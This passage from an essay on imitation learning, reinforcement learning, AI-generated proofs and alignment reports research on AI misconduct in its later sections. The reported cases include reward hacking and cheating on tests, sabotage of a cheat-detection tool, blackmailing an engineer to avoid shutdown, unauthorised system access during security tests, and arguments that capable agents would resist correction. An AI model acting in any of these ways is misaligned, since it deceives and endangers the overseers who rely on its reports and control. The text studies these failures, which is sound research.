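If one attempt in five is correct and the model never rejects a correct one, its accuracy is 20 per cent when it accepts every mistake and 33 per cent when it catches half of them. As the numbers grew longer, the RL model kept rejecting roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its wrong answers, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell towards zero. The SFT model could write "let me recheck" but then usually repeated the same answer. Its first attempts also got worse faster than the RL model's, so catching mistakes explains only part of the gap.

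Adding more corrections to the training examples may not help. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of examples that correct a wrong answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The rate at which the trained models corrected their own errors stayed between about 4 and 6 per cent. One explanation is that the examples show someone else's mistakes, and a model needs practice at recognising its own. Fine-tuning a fresh model on the RL multiplier's attempts, including its rejected answers, would test whether a model can learn this skill by imitating one that already has it.

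### Gradient descent and the source of the data

Sutton claimed that when several solutions fit the training data, nothing in gradient descent favours the ones that generalise. SFT and RL both use gradient descent, so these experiments can't compare it with an alternative. They do show that its results depend heavily on what it is applied to, since the same algorithm produced broad improvement from one set of mathematics solutions and broad decline from another. Sutton could fairly say that this supports his claim, because people found by trial and error which number of passes, style of reasoning and mixture of sources worked.

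The proof in *RL's Razor* counts against the stronger reading of his claim because it identifies a systematic preference among perfect solutions. The preference comes from training on the model's own attempts, and nobody has to design it. But it favours solutions near the starting point, which generalise well only if the starting point was good. A delivery robot that circles each room before leaving would keep doing so under RL if circling didn't reduce its reward. A language model's habits, good and bad, come largely from pretraining, so when RL generalises well by preserving the good ones, that is partly due to imitation.

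The forgetting experiments weaken Sutton's argument that catastrophic forgetting shows deep learning generalises badly, because the same networks forgot a lot or very little depending on whose answers they learned from. They don't refute it, because each model learned one new task, while Sutton wants an agent that learns continually for years. Shenfeld and colleagues also say the pattern hasn't been tested in the largest models.

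His better evidence is that the most useful examples came from a model that had practised. How strong this evidence is depends on how well SFT would work on 138,000 attempts by the original model, before any RL, which Hou and colleagues didn't test. If that also brought the average close to 43.8, the attempts would be valuable mainly because they resemble the student's own writing. If it fell well short, the student must have been copying something the practised model had learned through practice, either a new ability or a more reliable use of an old one.

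## Whether a system trained on human data can go beyond it

If practice only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, the people who wrote its training data may limit what it can do. But a model trained by imitation can do better than everyone it imitates, even though its loss is lowest when it matches them exactly. The delivery robot's guide goes for coffee on one trip in ten and averages 7.9 points, and a perfect clone of the guide does the same. A robot that always picks the door the guide chose most often never goes for coffee and scores 8 every time, without being given any information about rewards.

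### Outplaying the teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for any case where an imitator earns more than the best of the experts who produced its data. If $k$ experts contribute equally, an ideal imitator learns the average of their policies:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a position and $y$ a move. A program that draws its moves from this average earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. But most programs can also lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest options. Near zero, the program always plays the likeliest move, so in effect the experts vote.

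A program that always plays the most common human move avoids errors that players make independently but amplifies errors they share. Suppose every player finds the one good move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among six blunders. A program that picks each move as often as the players do also finds the good move 40 per cent of the time. A program that takes the most common move always finds it, because each blunder is played only 10 per cent of the time. But if half the players make the same blunder and 40 per cent find the good move, the program that takes the most common move blunders every time.

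Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that such mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The moves in the 1500 data were also less varied in common positions, so a majority vote over them would cancel fewer errors.

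Most of the gain came from a few critical positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the increase was more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that the model found solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

Imitators may have more room to improve by combining what different people know, because the web contains many facts and methods that nobody has yet put together. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill generalisation, and distinguish it from cancelling errors and from relying on the right expert for each case. For example, if one writer knows where a factory is and another knows which laws apply in that place, a model trained on both could work out which laws apply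 to the factory, even if neither writer could. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped models surpass their sources.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human experts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a network trained to predict experts' moves, which got 57 per cent of them right in positions it hadn't seen. Reinforcement learning through self-play then produced a version that beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. Self-play also supplied the data for a value network, which estimated who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo used its networks to search through possible continuations. It had learned from human games which moves to consider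 first, but the search could lead it to choose others. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

Silver, Huang and colleagues also found that the search worked better with candidate moves from the network trained to imitate human players than from the stronger network trained by self-play. They thought this was because people choose a more varied set of promising moves. Reinforcement learning had improved the network's first choice but made its range of choices less useful for the search.

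AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, started from random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a copy of the same network trained only to predict human moves. The copy remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it began with human games and then used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it also relied on some hand-made descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain its defeat. AlphaZero then extended the self-taught method to chess and shogi.

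These programs show that a system trained on human data can go beyond it when the system can also play and search, and that learning Go doesn't require human data at all. All of them were given the rules, although MuZero later succeeded without being given them.

### Counting attempts

Nobody has trained a language model to prove theorems from a random start, so the dispute there is about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what pretraining already put within its reach. Researchers measure reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

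$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, one attempt almost never succeeds, but a thousand attempts succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time.

When averaged over several problems, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves two test problems with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01 before reinforcement learning, which raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, while the average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

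*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models from several families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt kept rising, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

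Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. They also found that the solutions written by models trained with reinforcement learning were already among those the base model was likely to produce. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger one by fine-tuning on its solutions. This did widen the range of problems a model could solve, unlike reinforcement learning, although the stronger model had to have the ability already.

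The finding depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct answer. On long problems, reinforcement can bring a solution within practical reach by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a proof needs five steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten. It completes the proof once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a thousand attempts have only a 1 per cent chance of producing it. If reinforcement raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, a single attempt succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

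### Moving the limit

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend that reach. A model learns nothing from a problem during reinforcement learning if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a success probability of $p = 0.001$, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds only 1.6 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems the model solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems before applying reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

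Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, though the change varied widely between models. The table shows results on one of the tests, the 2024 AIME competition.

| Solved within 256 attempts (AIME 2024) | Base model | Ordinary RL | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
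| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

The base models failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each model's failures separately. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these. But the total number of failures fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 28 per cent of the time.

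The last row of the table is suspicious because DeepSeek reported a score of 86 per cent on the same competition when it released this model. Cai and colleagues' test may have cut off the model's long answers or misread them. If so, some of the measured gains may come from learning to give answers the test could score.

The larger difficulty is that the new ideas came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues don't report what the students could do after fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions but before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their result which stage extended what the models could do. The result does show that a few dozen examples per cycle, chosen at the edge of a model's ability, are enough to start the process. They also cite more direct evidence against Yue and colleagues, in particular the 2025 ProRL study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which found that longer, carefully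 controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers a more direct test, because a system can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the work innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reported that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that another internal model solved ten more open problems in August.

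Much bigger results followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible while covering at least one end of every street. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. The proof implies that even guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard, so no fast program can do it unless a huge class of apparently hard problems is easy. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

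Later that month OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on.

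On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

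None of these systems had a finished human proof to imitate, so in that sense they went beyond human data. How new their ideas were is harder to judge, and the answer differs between proofs. Moshkovitz describes real invention, whereas the Yang–Mills proof extends a line of human work. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes an intermediate case. Henry Yuen had worked as a graduate student on one of the ten problems solved in August, and the AI proof starts where his paper stopped, using tricks that were probably each known to someone in another field. That sounds like the skill generalisation that Abreu and colleagues describe. Before mathematicians can judge how new the Riemann hypothesis proof is, they have to work out what its 17 million lines do. They have already done this for an AI proof from October of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose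 implications one mathematician called "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Little is publicly known about how the companies trained the systems behind these proofs. Douglas and colleagues call the Yang–Mills proof an "LLM produced result", so a language model wrote it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its public models, describes years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. If the internal models were trained similarly, the proofs are evidence of what imitation and reinforcement learning can achieve together, but not of what either would achieve alone.

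A dispute over another famous problem shows why the training data matter. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related questions with Alpöge, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and wasn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work early. Unless outsiders know what material a model had access to, they can establish that a proof is new but not how much of it the model contributed.

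### Rules that come free

Sutton replies to such results that mathematics is a special case, because the model of the world is given. This is true of Lean. Given the current state of a proof and a proposed step, Lean returns the next state or rejects the step, so it is a perfect transition model. It also provides a perfect reward. A Go program has the same two advantages.

Pass@k also matters more in practice when a program can recognise the correct answer, because a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is then useful as long as somebody can pay for the attempts. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes 10,000 agents working on the Navier-Stokes problem. If each had independently had one chance in 10,000 of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 63 per cent. For such projects, a small improvement in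 pass@1 may therefore matter less than the range of ideas the model can produce.

To find the proofs, the systems had to choose well which definitions to introduce and which partial results to pursue. Mathematicians have had the rules of logic for more than a century, but a program that applied them at random would never reach the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaGo's networks made the same kind of choice by suggesting moves and evaluating positions. A model paired with a checker can make major discoveries, so Sutton's claim that generative AI can't make real discoveries now holds only for models without one.

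Even in mathematics, the checker doesn't evaluate everything. Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. Answering that took experts who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. In most research, such judgements make up a much larger share of the work.

The research group Epoch AI tested current models on that sort of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.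 On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

Suppose one in a hundred of a system's research reports is excellent. If the system can recognise an excellent report, it will have one to deliver after writing a few hundred. If it chooses at random, the report it delivers will be excellent 1 per cent of the time, however many it writes. If it favours the wrong features, it will do worse.

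Sutton expects the current method to struggle with work of this kind. If it does, human data may not be the cause. A system might only be able to rework existing ideas, or it might produce good new ones but fail to recognise them. To help find out which, researchers could give one system thousands of attempts at an open-ended research task and have experts choose the best.

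## What each account implies for alignment

When a system goes beyond human data in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm the result, but nothing comparable exists for an agent that runs somebody's business. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users want, including in situations nobody tested. Imitation and reward could each cause alignment to fail in different ways.

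Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for the number of parcels that a scanner at the lab door counts. It may learn to carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner all day. A clone trained to imitate the guide won't do this, because the guide never did. But if the guide sometimes opened other people's letters, the clone will too.

### Where the competence comes from

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, bases an argument about advanced AI on this contrast. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, starts from the fact that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive. If an AI founds a successful company, something must explain how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have learned to do what skilled people do, or it may want certain outcomes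 and search for ways to achieve them. He calls the second consequentialism and expects it to be ruthless by default. For example, he thinks an agent penalised for lying learns that it is bad to get caught lying.

*Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier post by Byrnes, explains why he thinks pretraining is safer. Training on words that people wrote makes a model more likely to write those words itself, and Byrnes says nothing in a brain works this way. In his example, an agent without social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if it already wants some. Most people also pick up a sense of what one ought to do, because evolution gave them a desire to fit in. A language model acquires people's manners and skills through the same training, so Byrnes takes a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't scheming.

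He attributes 99 per cent of current models' skilled behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with invented numbers. An untrained network might produce a certain difficult proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent and later training to 30 per cent. In bits, the two contributions are

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

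so pretraining supplies 95 per cent of the total. But this is a poor guide to safety, because the same eight bits could raise a way of cheating from one attempt in a thousand to nearly one in three.

Byrnes expects later training to make models less safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, which he thinks favours the temporary kind of kindness. If he is right, misconduct should increase as developers rely more on verifiable rewards, unless they find a way to prevent it.

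### Can people keep correcting the reward?

Silver and Sutton accept that agents that learn from experience will increase some risks. Such agents would act for long periods with fewer chances for people to intervene, and they may be harder to interpret if they stop thinking in human terms. Working out an agent's transition model from its choices, as Richens and colleagues did, might help a little with interpretation. Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. People could also correct a bad reward gradually, for example by changing the reward of a paperclip-making system at the first signs of concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for one another, and say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

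Byrnes, who had earlier made a similar objection to LeCun's design, replied to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Their fitness agent gets part of its reward from the user's step count, so it could earn that reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that measures something other than what the designer wanted.

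The other problem he raises is goal misgeneralisation. An agent plans using its learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. This is good for the person, but if an AI agent avoided reward in the same way, its programmer couldn't rely on the reward to steer it.

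Byrnes grants that developers can deal with both problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle. The two sides therefore agree about weak agents. No experiment on current systems can settle their disagreement, which is about whether signs of human concern would still affect the reward when a much stronger agent had an incentive to hide what caused the concern.

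### Is the contrast too sharp?

A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post objected that a model built by imitating people might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning made it better at pursuing them. People are a precedent for this, since Byrnes credits human invention to reinforcement learning and planning in the brain, and most people aren't ruthless. The reader added that a perfect imitation of people would invent new things, since people invented writing without examples to copy.

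Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He claims that this method would work only if it depended on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people. He also thinks that models can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but not the process by which that person learned it.

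This answer concerns systems that learn on their own for a very long time, so it gives less reason to expect ruthlessness from a model that does a few months of reinforcement learning and then stops. One can also share much of the worry without accepting the strict either/or. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

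Imitation isn't reliably safe either. Text on the internet includes lies, scams and a lot of fiction about computers that kill people, so a model that has learned to continue this text has also learned to continue those parts.

### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

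The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security class. Models trained on this version learned to write the same code but showed almost no broad misconduct, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such answers and takes on the rest of that author's character. Anthropic describes a related theory, the persona selection model, as a possible reason why AI assistants behave like people. Bayes' rule shows how the inference could work. Suppose the model starts by giving one chance in a thousand to a malicious author, who hides a flaw in half of all programs, while an honest author leaves one in 5 per cent. After $n$ flawed programs, the odds on malice are

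$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{n} \times \frac{1}{999}$$

The odds that the author is malicious are about even after three programs and about 1,000 to 1 in favour after six. If the user asked for the flaw, a malicious author and a well-meaning one would both supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. This matches the control, though gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. The theory also doesn't explain why the model should infer malice rather than incompetence, since a very bad programmer would leave just as many flaws.

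*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that responded strongly to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. The researchers also produced broad misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, so the effect isn't limited to training a model to copy examples.

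Weakened safety training can't fully explain why Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers. They compared it with a model trained to comply with harmful requests. That model complied more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on inductive bias. Models trained on bad medical advice became broadly misaligned unless the researchers added a penalty for changing their behaviour on other subjects. Becoming generally harmful fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful only on medicine, so training found that solution first. This explanation may be compatible with the author theory, because general harmfulness could be a small change precisely when the network already represents harmful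 characters.

The control with the security class is hard to explain if models copy only surface patterns, but it fits the view that predicting text involves modelling the people who wrote it. On that view, imitation is a less predictable route to safe behaviour, because what a model learns from an example depends on what the example implies about its author. Even harmless data can have such effects. Ren and colleagues found that data containing long mathematical reasoning made their models more willing to help with harmful requests.

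### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that they knew allowed such tricks.

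At about the time the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misconduct got worse. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Training with human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Pursuit of reward alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since the same cheats earned the same reward with either prompt. Byrnes expects training on results to produce cheating, but the author theory better explains why the cheating spread to sabotage and why permission largely stopped that spread. Under that theory, permission matters because a programmer who cheats with permission isn't showing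 bad character.

Some real incidents resemble Byrnes's prediction more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, and to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The developers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the cases don't show how often models in ordinary use would do the same.

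### Teaching reasons

If narrow training can spread bad conduct, developers would like to know whether it can also spread good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In invented scenarios, models with a strong goal sometimes acted unethically to protect themselves or that goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three such tests for Claude Sonnet 4 after various kinds of fine-tuning.

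| Fine-tuning data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

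Training on ten thousand examples of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation hardly helped. Adding the reasons helped a great deal. So did training on advice to users, although in those examples the model only answered questions and took no action. The last row shows that unfamiliar scenarios weren't enough by themselves. Without the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the advice was little better than no training.

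Training on test-like scenarios improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations help a passive learner work out which features of an example matter.

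Kutasov and colleagues traced the original failure mainly to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The dangerous plan apparently came from human writing, so imitation caused the problem and also helped to fix it.

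These gains survived a later round of reinforcement learning. That is a mildly encouraging sign that good habits learned by imitation can last, but the round rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which is the case Byrnes worries about most.

Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues agree with Lindsey about training on examples of good behaviour alone, but they have more confidence in the better methods, which they had tested mainly on smaller, older models and a few kinds of scenario. Lindsey also reports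 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The advice data taught models to give good reasons in their answers, but those reasons are less reassuring if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

### A cheat in the shared record

A model's behaviour can also change without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Working alone, a small OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted,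 compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents may have copied the cheat, or they may have worked out what would earn approval. Some results fit reward-seeking better than imitation. When single agents read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, with no example to imitate. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

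But 68 per cent is still a large majority, and we would not expect an agent that wants approval to choose a cheat that an audit has punished. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Imitation seems to explain this result better, although a reward-seeker could also have used the record to learn a working method for passing the test. Vaid considers it plausible both that the record made cheating seem permitted and that it showed agents how to cheat.

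The habit carried over to a second problem within the same conversation. The record for the new problem was empty, but 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the conversation. An agent can therefore behave well when tested alone and badly in a team, with the same weights.

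Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Like the other commercial models, it was trained with both imitation and reinforcement, so neither method makes copying a cheat inevitable. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain part of the gap, but also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

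## Whether having a world model amounts to understanding

Claude behaved better after training on ethical reasons than after training on examples alone, and one might infer that the model had understood the reasons. Some researchers similarly infer that a model understands the world from evidence that it models the world. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that the work on Othello-GPT was a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and that to some extent they do understand the world.

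Whether a network has a world model and whether it understands are separate questions. Researchers can check whether a network represents an Othello board by probing and editing its activations. Whether it understands the game also depends on what understanding is, and there is no universally accepted definition, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Melanie Mitchell reports a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split almost evenly.

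### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for "no" comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to convey. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation, because it sees many expressions but never the intents.

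In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how the second castaway will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in his place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then the first castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which the other castaway often wrote. She may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

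Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for help with a bear attack and got no useful advice. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". None of the five continuations they printed gave the answer eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

That prediction was wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, does addition with 28 neurons in one layer and uses the same neurons to work out which month comes eight months after June. The model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

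### What text gives away

The usual reply to the octopus argument is that text reflects some of the world's structure. Suppose the castaways mention that the village of Ash is 3 kilometres from Birch and 6 from Cole, and that Birch is 4 from Cole. If the octopus later saw an aerial photograph of three unlabelled villages the same distances apart, it could name all three, because only one assignment of names fits. If the distances were all equal, every assignment would fit, and the octopus couldn't tell which village was which.

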